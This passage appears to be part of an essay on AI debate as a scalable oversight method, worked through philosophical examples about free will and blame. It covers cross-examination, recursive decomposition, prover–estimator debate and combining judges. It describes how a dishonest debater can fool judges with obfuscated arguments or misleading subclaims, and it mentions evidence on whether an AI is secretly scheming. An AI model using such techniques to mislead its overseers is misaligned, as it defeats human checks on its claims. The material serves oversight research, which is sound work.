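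A journal's referees question authors in writing before publication. The editor can insist on an answer, but the exchange often takes months, and the author can rewrite the paper to avoid the difficulty. Readers usually see only the final version. Everyone can read a published reply to a paper, but the paper's author may take years to answer it or never answer. An author who does respond has had time to study the objection and reinterpret the original wording.

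A copy of an AI debater can't leave the conversation or delay its answer. If it is evasive, the opponent can show the judge. The opponent can also compare its answer with those of other copies that haven't heard the earlier questions. A philosopher's critics can't do this, because there are no independent copies of the philosopher from when they wrote the sentence being questioned.

Barnes and Christiano suggest approximating cross-examination for human debaters by giving each debater a teammate, who reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers questions about it. This encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean. A reader of the 2020 write-up warned that, in a similar scheme, an opponent could ask something so obscure that even honest teammates would answer it differently.

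### A debater who changes the meaning of "could"

Cross-examination could expose a common fault in arguments about free will. Suppose Bob argues that determinism rules out blame:

1. If determinism is true, nobody could have done otherwise.
2. People are not to blame for what they did if they could not have done otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is to blame for anything.

He supports the second premise with an example. A man tied to a chair hears a child fall into a pond and doesn't help. We don't blame him, because he could not have done otherwise.

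"Could have done otherwise" has two senses here. In the weak sense, people could have done otherwise if they would have acted differently had they wanted to. In the strong sense, they could have done otherwise only if a different action was possible given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Bob's first premise is true in the strong sense but false in the weak one, since many people in a deterministic world would have acted differently had they wanted to. His example supports the second premise only in the weak sense, because the man would have stayed in the chair even if he had wanted to help.

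Alice puts two questions to separate copies of Bob, both saved just after he gave the argument and the example. She tells each copy to assume determinism is true.

- **Dana's lie:** Dana lied to a friend. Nobody forced her to, and she would have told the truth had she wanted to. Could she have done otherwise?
- **The untied man:** Suppose the man had not been tied up and stayed in his chair because he didn't want to help. Could he have done otherwise?

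| Dana's lie | The untied man | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob is using the weak sense, and his first premise is false. |
| No | No | Bob is using the strong sense. The ropes make no difference to whether the man could have done otherwise, so the example doesn't support the second premise. |
| No | Yes | Bob has changed the meaning of the phrase, and Alice can quote both answers. |

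A copy that hears only about Dana has reason to say no, to protect the first premise, while one that hears only about the untied man has reason to say yes, because Bob's example depends on the ropes. If Alice had put both questions to Bob in turn, he could have anticipated the conflict and made his second answer consistent with his first. The judge can recognise the contradiction without an opinion about free will.

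In this simple example, one direct question about the two senses might have been enough. Copies would be more useful in a longer argument that also relied on unclear uses of "want", "force" and "blame", where the judge could not keep every combination of meanings in mind.

### Two consistent debaters

Now suppose Bob makes a better argument. He drops the example of the man in the chair and says from the start that he means the strong sense. His second premise is that people are to blame only if they could have acted differently given the same past and the same laws of nature. Alice rejects it. She thinks the weak sense is enough for blame, as long as nobody forced or manipulated the person. Copies of each debater give the same answers every time.

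Alice and Bob agree that the past and the laws of nature determined that Dana would lie, that nobody forced her to, and that she would have told the truth if she had wanted to. They disagree only about whether she is to blame.

More questions show what each debater has to accept. Alice asks whether someone who spent months planning a murder would be blameless in a deterministic world. Bob says yes, though we could still lock the murderer up to protect other people. Bob asks whether a person is to blame for lying if a scientist secretly implanted the desire to lie. Alice says no, because the scientist interfered. Bob asks why it matters whether a desire came from a scientist or from events before the person was born. Alice answers that an ordinary upbringing is not interference. The judge may find some of these answers hard to believe, but none of them contradicts another.

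The debaters have found the premise they disagree on, perhaps in a few minutes. The judge still has to decide whether that premise is true, and two judges with different intuitions about Dana could reach opposite verdicts.

Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to look for evidence that the other has lied or misled, which can be much easier than weighing two whole cases. That is little help in this debate, because neither Alice nor Bob has lied and the judge still has to weigh their cases. Buhl and colleagues avoid some disputes of this kind by limiting their safety case to questions about AI research that do not involve value judgements.

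A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that many lasting disagreements are like this, because people's worldviews are nearly self-consistent. An atheist may object that God would have to be even more complex than the living things he is supposed to explain. A Christian can reply that God is perfectly simple, which follows from a different account of simplicity. Each side can keep answering without contradicting itself.

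### How much philosophical disagreement is verbal

Questioning can also reveal that two consistent debaters don't really disagree. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. In his example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

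To find such cases, Chalmers suggests asking both sides to restate their disagreement without the disputed word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, and if they can, they have a clearer question to discuss. Alice and Bob can drop both "free will" and "could have done otherwise" and still disagree about whether Dana is to blame, so their dispute is not just about those words.

Chalmers thinks the result depends on who is arguing. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom might agree on how much moral responsibility determinism allows, and disagree only about whether that is enough to count as free will. P. F. Strawson and his son Galen seem to disagree about moral responsibility itself. John Fischer and van Inwagen mainly disagree about whether people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. Cross-examination could end a dispute like the first, but would only clarify the other two.

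Nobody has counted how many philosophical disputes are verbal. Chalmers's impression is that verbal disputes trouble the literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", including knowledge, justice, causation and free will, but that each of these debates also has substantive elements. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he says that more philosophical disputes are substantive than was believed by the twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to dismiss even the mind–body problem as verbal.

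If Chalmers is right, cross-examination would improve many philosophical debates but settle few of the big ones. The longest-running disputes are probably the least likely to depend on a hidden change of meaning, because their participants have had years to find it. The disputes over the consequence argument and Rowe's fawn fit this pattern. AI debaters may find more confusion to clear up in newer questions, which fewer people have worked on.

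Debaters could also be too quick to call a dispute verbal. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so a wrong diagnosis would end a real disagreement too soon. Cappelen and McKeever, replying to Chalmers, argue that much of philosophy, unlike physics, centres on the concepts people ordinarily use. On that view, Alice and Bob can't just give the two senses of "could" different names and move on, because they may want to know which sense matters when people ordinarily blame each other.

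Banning words has a limit as well. Chalmers points out that if a language had only one moral word, such as "good", its speakers couldn't restate a moral disagreement without that word, even if the disagreement was real. He thinks English has few words this basic, but "blame" may bring Alice and Bob close to one. They could replace "Dana is to blame" with "Dana deserves criticism", and then try to replace "deserves". If they run out of simpler words and still disagree, every copy of Bob that Alice asks will give her the answer she already has.

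## What breaking an argument into narrow claims adds

Cross-examination clarifies what a debater means but doesn't shorten the argument. The full case for a new medicine, or for a view about free will, may have thousands of steps, and no judge has time to check them all. Debaters can therefore use decomposition, which means splitting a large claim into narrower ones that the judge can consider separately.

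### One path through the argument

In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims that together support it. The opponent attacks the subclaim that looks weakest, the first debater splits that one, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. The judge rules only on this last claim, called the leaf question. In the prime-counting game, this process reduced a false total for the primes below 1,000 to a question about one number.

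*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the program uses, without having to understand the rest of the code.

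An answer about one step is informative about the whole program only if the reviewer chose that step well. Buhl and colleagues make this precise by comparing debate with an imaginary computation, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument, follow each line to its end, and put every leaf question to a human judge or a model of one. M would be too large to run. If every claim had five subclaims and the debate lasted ten rounds, there would be nearly ten million leaves. Debate aims to reach the answer M would give while visiting only one leaf.

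This can work because, as in the holiday debate, a case that survives the best attack would probably have survived the others. But the debaters have to be able to predict how each line of argument would end. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, yet the result is good evidence of which of two strong players is better.

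Proponents expect recursive debate to reward honesty more than ordinary debates do. A politician who makes fifty claims in a speech can hide a false one and still leave a good impression. In a recursive debate, the opponent can point the judge directly to the false claim, and a debater can lose the whole debate over one inconsistency.

Even a debate that matched M perfectly would give true answers only if M did, and Buhl and colleagues treat M's accuracy as a hypothesis. They see several ways it could fail. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument that people could follow. For example, an experienced researcher may know from hundreds of past projects that a new one will fail, without being able to prove it. Some falsehoods may have arguments that look sound at every leaf, for example because a word changes its meaning between subclaims. And if people share a mistaken view about some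 kind of question, putting that question to them repeatedly, as M does, would produce the wrong answer each time. Searching the whole tree would reveal every flaw a judge can recognise, but it wouldn't improve the judge's ability to recognise them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursive debate also fails if the opponent can't tell which subclaim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in their tests with human debaters and judges. Even after they had fixed several other problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Such obfuscated arguments also limit cross-examination.

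Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the product of two huge, randomly chosen primes. A fast test shows that this number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Alice and Bob can both run the fast test, so they know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones. If he has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right each time, his chance of following the flaw through six rounds is one in a million.

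When Bob fails to find a flaw, the judge can't tell whether Alice's argument is sound or has a flaw too hard to find. Ruling for Alice would reward obfuscation, and ruling for Bob would punish honest debaters whose arguments are long. The theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* doesn't help, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find any flaw.

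Doubly-efficient debate removes the need to guess, because Alice has to write out every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument broken into steps a person could judge can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. In the programming example, the author would have to document every line fully enough to answer every reasonable objection.

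### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
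3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system works out what these imply about the current claim and compares that with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the number has moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it has moved the other way.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with it.
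6. At the end, a human judge answers the leaf question. Alice gains if Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow each round, so that exposing Bob late in the debate outweighs anything he won earlier.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and give no chance to all ten being true. Alice can gain only by pointing to a probability that is badly wrong, and whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's 90 per cent is nearly right. Similarly, code reviewers can be fairly sure that a badly organised program contains bugs without knowing where, and ask for more tests before they approve it.

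If Alice is honest and Bob isn't, Bob can either keep giving false probabilities until the human judge contradicts him, or switch to true ones and contradict himself. Alice gets a reward in both cases.

The theorem has practical limits. It shows that Bob has a strategy for holding his own against a dishonest Alice without using vastly more computing power than she does. But the bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, so Alice can't make many at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, so it doesn't show developers how to train him.

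### When small doubts add up

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't produce a large error about the conclusion. Suppose the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if

chance of error about the conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors on different subclaims are related. A low ρ means a robust argument.

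Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to bring that share down to half, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or thirty thousand. In an argument that needs all its premises, by contrast, ρ equals the number of premises. With five premises, a 10 per cent doubt about each can add up to a 50 per cent doubt about the conclusion. With ten, it can add up to 100 per cent and leave the conclusion unproven, as in Alice's obfuscated argument.

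Stability also determines how many debates training takes. Developers need roughly ρⁿ debates, where n is the number of rounds, before they see a useful training signal. If every claim rests on five necessary premises, ten rounds would take nearly ten million debates, as many as there are leaves. If any three of the five premises would be enough, ρ falls to 5/3 and ten rounds would take about 165 debates.

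If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses, even when she is right and both debaters know it. The rules have to work this way because they can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that accompanied the original paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever the leaf claims have enough independent evidence behind them. Barnes replied in the comments that this condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs in which every step has to be right. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem and redefined stability in a way that can accommodate such arguments, but with the drawback just described. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, likewise describes the earlier solution as limited to problems that split stably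 enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions divide into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step of a proof, but a computer can check the steps. Scientific claims rest on noisy evidence, but there is usually so much of it that no single piece is essential. Many philosophical arguments fit neither group, because they depend on every premise, as a proof does, but no computer can check whether the premises are true.

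### Five premises about blame

Bob's argument that determinism rules out blame came down to a single disputed premise. A fuller version, based on the consequence argument, has five:

1. Nobody has a choice about what happened in the distant past.
2. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
3. If nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about the two taken together.
4. If nobody has a choice about a fact, nobody has a choice about anything it guarantees.
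5. People are not to blame for anything they had no choice about.

If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together guarantee that Dana lied to her friend. The five premises imply that, if determinism is true, Dana is not to blame.

Splitting up the argument helps Alice find a fault in it. She offers a counterexample to the third premise, a coin that stayed in your pocket all day. You had no choice about its not landing heads, because you couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But you did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because you could have tossed it. The judge can see that the premise is false without having an opinion about free will.

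Bob repairs the premise by changing his definition. He now says you have a choice about a fact if something you could have done *might* have made it false. Tossing the coin might have made it land heads, so by this definition you did have a choice about its not landing heads, and Alice's example no longer works. Philosophers have had much the same exchange in print.

Suppose the judge now gives each premise a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five are true depends on how they are related.

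| How the premises are related | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| They stand or fall together, perhaps because all depend on Bob's definition of "choice" | 0.90 |
| They are independent | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| At most one of them can be false | 0.50 |

Bob's conclusion follows from his premises, so it must be at least as likely as all of them being true together. A judge who gives every premise a probability of 0.9 therefore has to give the conclusion at least 0.5. But before hearing the argument, this judge gave it 0.2. Dana lied because she wanted to, and the judge thinks she would be to blame whatever physicists discover about determinism.

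The judge has to change something, and logic doesn't determine what. If the premises are independent, and nothing else supports the conclusion, all of these responses are coherent:

| Response | Probability of the premises | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the conclusion | 0.90 each | about 0.59 |
| Reject the premise about blame | 0.30 for that premise, 0.90 for each of the others | about 0.20 |
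| Doubt every premise a little more | 0.72 each | about 0.20 |

### What the leaf question leaves out

A judge who sees only a leaf question can't choose between these responses. Suppose the judge has to rule on the premise about blame, and is asked whether people are to blame for things they had no choice about. The judge thinks of the man tied to a chair who couldn't save a drowning child, and says no. This is a reasonable answer, but it also helps to excuse Dana, whom the question doesn't mention. A judge who noticed this might have treated Dana's case as evidence against the premise.

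Alice can reverse the argument by starting from the claim that Dana would be to blame even if determinism were true, which the judge gives a probability of 0.8. She adds Bob's first four premises and concludes that people can be to blame for things they had no choice about. This argument is also valid, and each of its premises looks plausible on its own.

Together, the debaters have made six claims that can't all be true. At least one must be false, so the judge's doubts about them should add up to at least 1, but they add up to only 0.7: 0.1 for each of Bob's five premises and 0.2 for Alice's claim about Dana. No leaf question would reveal this mistake, because each answer is reasonable on its own. Running all of M wouldn't reveal it either if M's judges saw only the leaves.

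Philosophers often deal with such conflicts by seeking what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They go back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever they find easier to give up, until the two fit together. One person might drop the principle about blame because of Dana, while another might keep it and decide that Dana was unlucky instead of guilty. The result may depend on where someone starts, just as philosophers' judgments about the runaway boxcar depended on which case they read first.

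The debaters could present the conflict to the judge and ask which of the six claims is false. That question would be fairer but no longer narrow, since the judge would have to weigh the whole argument at once. Decomposition would still have helped by putting the claims side by side, where the judge can see that they conflict. Someone who met them in different chapters of a book might never notice.

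Automated methods can easily hide the choice too. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes how a language model can estimate the probability that its own work is correct. The model splits a claim into subclaims that are each necessary, jointly sufficient and assumed to be independent. For a claim about a repaired program, these might be "the reported bug is gone" and "there are no new bugs". If we treated Bob's premises this way, we would multiply five 0.9s together and report 0.59, whatever the judge thought about Dana.

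### Tests of judging one step at a time

People can sometimes recognise a bad step without seeing the rest of an argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) made short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, but not the review or the other steps. Judgments based on the main claim alone were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Combining people's judgments of the separate steps did better, whether the arguments had one level of subclaims or two. Ought called its analysis exploratory and warned of limitations in its methods. It compared these results only with judgments made without any argument, so the experiment doesn't show that several people who each see one step do as well as one person who reads everything.

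More recent tests have used AI models as judges. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that splits compound claims. One claim about a gene's effects on nerve cells combined two findings that matched the evidence with a third that contradicted it. The system accepted the claim when judging it as a whole, but rejected the false part when judging the three parts separately. Claims like this suit decomposition best, because each part has its own answer and a single false part makes the whole claim false.

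Splitting an argument can also make it harder to judge correctly. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions reduced a language model's accuracy, mainly because some questions were about side issues and misled it. A debater in philosophy could mislead a judge this way on purpose, by choosing subclaims that are easy to defend but hardly bear on the conclusion.

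*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models on claims with mixed evidence. The right verdict was "conflicting", but the models often chose a side. Making them list the evidence for and against first roughly halved this error. In one sample, however, it removed 17 verdicts that wrongly chose a side and produced 11 new, wrong verdicts of "conflicting". The models became more likely to call evidence mixed, but no better at recognising when it was. A human judge who reads a list of points on both sides of a philosophical question might react the same way.

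Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full training test of prover–estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. They used small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, and questions about long passages of text. A stronger model answered the leaf questions in place of a human judge. Training did not reliably improve Bob's probabilities, and his accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Alice's rewards stayed near or below zero. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and in one sample debate the leaf question was not directly related to the subclaim above it.

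Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their models were very weak by the standards of 2026, the debates were short, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The failure does show how much the method depends on a good split. The theorem assumes that Alice can produce one, and a judge who sees only the leaf can't check whether she did.

None of these experiments measured how much a judge of philosophy misses by looking at premises separately. Researchers could measure this by asking one group to rate Bob's five premises without his conclusion and another to rate them with it. If the second group gave lower ratings, the judges would be using their opinion of the conclusion to assess the premises, and leaf questions would omit something that matters to them.

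### Evidence that shares a weakness

Judges who see one subclaim at a time also cannot easily tell how the subclaims are related. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory solution to this problem. They imagine ten research papers on whether a new AI system is scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own. Each paper gives some evidence that it isn't.

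Suppose each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the overall conclusion holds unless at least six are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. But the papers may all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if an error in that theory would make them all wrong and they are otherwise sound, the chance is 1 in 10. Shared assumptions made Bob's conclusion about Dana more likely because his argument had fewer separate ways to fail, but they weaken a collection of evidence because one error can make all the papers wrong.

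These connections can be hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them do. For example, if you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, you can't infer from one coin how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these three facts determine the third.

Most oversight methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that the parts are easy to put back together. A debate usually splits a claim into a deductive argument, so if the subclaims are true, the claim is true. But a safety assessment must combine probabilities, and the result depends on how they are related. In prover–estimator debate, Bob estimates those relations, but an honest Alice is guaranteed to win only when her argument would hold up whatever they were. This protects against wrongly treating subclaims as independent, but it excludes arguments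 that rely on subclaims that really are independent.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest looking to the methods engineers use to map how pieces of safety evidence depend on each other. They also suggest having AI systems replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so people have less to combine.

They add that some of the parts will still require judgment. For example, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to another, and experts may disagree. Decomposition helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and it is an open question whether they are. In Bob's argument, the premise about the distant past is much easier to judge than the original question, but the premise about blame may be just as hard.

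Philosophers often offer several arguments for one conclusion, and these can share a weakness too. In one argument against physicalism, Mary is a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. Another argument involves a creature that is physically identical to you but has no experiences. Both arguments rely on the assumption that if we can't deduce facts about experience from physical facts, experience must involve something non-physical. A physicalist who rejects this assumption rejects both arguments, so the second adds less support than a judge might think.

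To win a prover–estimator debate about physicalism, Alice might need lines of evidence that don't share such an assumption. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who saw three pieces of evidence could tell whether they were independent. For these two arguments, the judge would have to decide whether they rest on one assumption or two, and philosophers could disagree about that too.

### Which philosophical questions split cleanly

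A question splits cleanly into narrow claims when people can judge each claim without knowing what it will be used to prove, and when nobody disputes how the claims combine. The validity of an argument is a good example, because debaters can translate the argument into formal logic and a computer can check every step. Questions about whether two positions are consistent often split cleanly too. Questions about what a philosopher wrote often do as well, because the judge can settle them with a quotation, though what the philosopher meant may be harder to settle.

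Attacks on general theories often work well for a different reason. A single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, so the judge doesn't have to combine verdicts on several claims. Gettier's cases worked like this, and so did Alice's coin. Such attacks depend on nearly everyone judging the case the same way. Recursive debate is therefore best suited to negative conclusions. Chalmers observed that philosophers already tend to agree on these, and AI debaters could probably produce many more.

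Some larger questions contain a narrower one that can be examined separately. A debate about free will might depend partly on whether brain activity predicts people's choices before they are aware of having made them. Scientists can investigate that, and a debater who misreports their results could lose when the opponent quotes a single passage from the study. The debaters would still need a premise linking the results to free will, and they would probably disagree about it.

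Questions about which moral theory is correct are hard to break into narrow claims. Every serious theory conflicts with some judgments that people are reluctant to give up. A consequentialist may have to accept harming one person to help several others, while someone who believes in strict duties may have to let a disaster happen rather than tell a lie. A debate can establish each of these conflicts at a separate leaf. Deciding which theory's conflicts are too serious to accept requires considering them all together, since how bad one seems depends on the alternatives.

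The question about Dana is of this kind. Debaters can show that the six claims conflict, remove ambiguities and discard versions of the premises that fail. Two judges could agree about all of this and still reject different claims. If the debaters then split the claim about blame into narrower ones, the judges would again have to choose between the new premises and what they already believe about Dana.

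## What combining many judges adds

Two judges can hear the same good debate about Dana and reject different premises. Developers could ask a hundred judges instead of two and combine their verdicts, which researchers call aggregation. They could count votes, give some votes more weight, or let the judges talk before deciding. How much this helps depends on why the judges disagree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

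The mathematical case for asking more people goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority voting. It has three assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* discusses in detail:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct whatever the judges decide.
- Every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and *p* is above one half.
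- The judges' verdicts are independent, so learning that one judge was right tells you nothing about whether another was.

If all three hold, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, a small improvement on a single judge. With 25 such judges, the figure rises to 84.6 per cent (*Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, 1000-Word Philosophy, 2022). If each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

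| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 57% | 43% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | 16% |

Real judges aren't equally good, and adding weaker ones can make the group less accurate. If one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, a majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time. Asking the best judge alone would be better, but we would need to know which judge that was.

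The restriction to two options matters less, because *Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to votes among several options. A judge choosing between three moral theories might pick the correct one 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent. That judge is usually wrong, but a thousand independent judges like this would almost always give the correct theory the most votes.

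### An error that every judge shares

Independence is much harder to achieve. Judges who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same evidence, speak the same language or learned the same way of thinking. In AI debate, all the judges of a given debate read the same transcript, so if a debater misses the best reply, none of them sees it.

Suppose that, with probability *q*, something about a question misleads every judge. The rest of the time the judges are independent, and *M* is the chance that a majority of them is right. Then

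accuracy of the majority = (1 − *q*) × *M*

Since *M* can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1 − *q*, however many judges vote. The table compares two sets of judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time overall. In the second set, a shared error misleads everyone on 20 per cent of questions, and each judge is right 75 per cent of the time on the others.

| Number of judges | Independent judges | Judges with a shared error |
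|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Testing judges one at a time wouldn't distinguish these sets, since every judge has the same score. In groups of three, the judges with the shared error even do slightly better. The difference matters only when someone tries to raise accuracy by adding judges.

Adding judges to a majority vote raises accuracy on questions people tend to get right and lowers it on questions they tend to get wrong. If each judge has a 20 per cent chance of answering a misleading question correctly, a majority of three has a 10 per cent chance and a majority of 101 has almost none.

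Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disaster question is a real example, since most philosophers chose the gamble under one wording and most rejected it under the other. If the two wordings describe the same choice and one option is better, a large group of philosophers would vote for the wrong option under one wording. If a coin toss decided which wording they saw, the group would be right half the time, whether it had a hundred members or a million.

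Judges can also make the same mistake because they all see the same misleading evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) considers jurors who learn about a case only through one body of evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If honest witnesses mistakenly identify a defendant, adding jurors doesn't help the defendant.

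Developers can guard against a misleading transcript by holding more debates on the same question. Suppose 20 per cent of transcripts mislead, and a large panel is nearly always right about the rest. A panel that reads one debate is then right about 80 per cent of the time. If three panels each read a separate debate, and the debates go wrong independently, a majority of the panels is right about 90 per cent of the time. Extra debates don't help if the judges are misled by an intuition they already had.

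### Philosophers as a jury

A survey of philosophers already combines many judges, most of whom have spent years on the arguments. The 2009 PhilPapers Survey had 931 respondents. If they had judged independently and each had a 55 per cent chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, the majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Some philosophers have used this kind of reasoning to defend holding philosophical opinions at all. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, describes the dispute. According to one sceptical argument, people who find that equally capable philosophers disagree with them should suspend judgment. Thomas Grundmann and Thomas Kelly reply that it matters how many are on each side. In Kelly's example, 50 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time split 30 to 20, and the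 majority is then more than 98 per cent likely to be right. Starting from even odds, the calculation is

odds that the majority is right = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^margin = (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

This formula gives absurd results when applied to the survey. Physicalists outnumbered non-physicalists by nearly 300. If each philosopher were independent and right just 55 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of physicalism would be more than a billion billion to one. A survey can't justify that much confidence in a theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a theorem implies large groups are infallible, we should treat that as an argument against its premises.

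Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson had already argued in 2012, before Grundmann and Kelly made their case, that philosophers' opinions are not independent. Philosophers who went to the same school, took the same classes or had the same adviser are likely to agree for that reason, so their opinions count for less together than they would separately. Neither side estimated how much less. Jaksland tries to, using a lower bound from the theory of voting. For a large group whose members are equally reliable,

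accuracy ≥ (*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)]

where *c* is the average correlation between two members' verdicts and accuracy means reading the shared evidence correctly. With *p* at 0.785 and *c* at 0.1, the majority is right about the evidence at least 83 per cent of the time, which is better than its average member. If *c* rises to 0.15, the guarantee falls to 76 per cent, which is worse. With *p* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.1 it is only 29 per cent. A group may do much better than its guarantee, so these figures don't show that correlated philosophers are poor judges, only that a modest correlation is enough to remove the assurance that they are good ones.

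Jaksland stipulates the figure of 0.785. He assumes that philosophers are sometimes entitled to their beliefs before they learn that others disagree, because the sceptical argument he answers grants this. Anyone who doubts that philosophers are reliable in the first place can reject that assumption.

Even under Condorcet's assumptions, asking more people wouldn't produce agreement. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of a million will split about 60 to 40, as a group of a hundred does. A larger group makes the majority more likely to be right but doesn't shrink the minority's share. The survey found pluralities of this sort on most questions. About a third of those who took a side on physicalism rejected it, and a bigger survey would measure that share more precisely.

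### Whether philosophers do better than chance

We can't tell from the vote alone whether the majority is right. As Goodin and Estlund point out, if Condorcet's assumptions about independence hold and a large group splits 60 to 40, its members must be right either about 60 per cent of the time or about 40 per cent. Someone has to decide which it is on other grounds.

The obvious evidence of reliability would be a track record. Weather forecasters have one because their predictions can be checked against the next day's weather. Philosophers have settled so few disputes that, in Jaksland's view, their reliability may be very hard to estimate. Historians could look up what most philosophers believed about a question before it was settled, but this would assume that today's philosophers have the right answer. The settled questions may also have been the easier ones.

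Another approach is to compare people who know more with people who know less. If opinion moved steadily towards one view as people learned the subject, that would be some evidence for the view. Scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true even about things nobody can observe, is an awkward case for this approach. Jaksland reports that 75.1 per cent of all respondents to the survey accepted it or leaned towards it, but only 59.6 per cent of the specialists in general philosophy of science did. The figure for everyone else is about 77 per cent.

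If scientific realism is true, the specialists were right less often than their colleagues. If it is false, at most 40 per cent of the specialists and 23 per cent of the others were right, so both groups did worse than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that specialists know of subtler positions and were less willing to pick a label, but the figures don't support the idea that philosophers are reliable and specialists more so.

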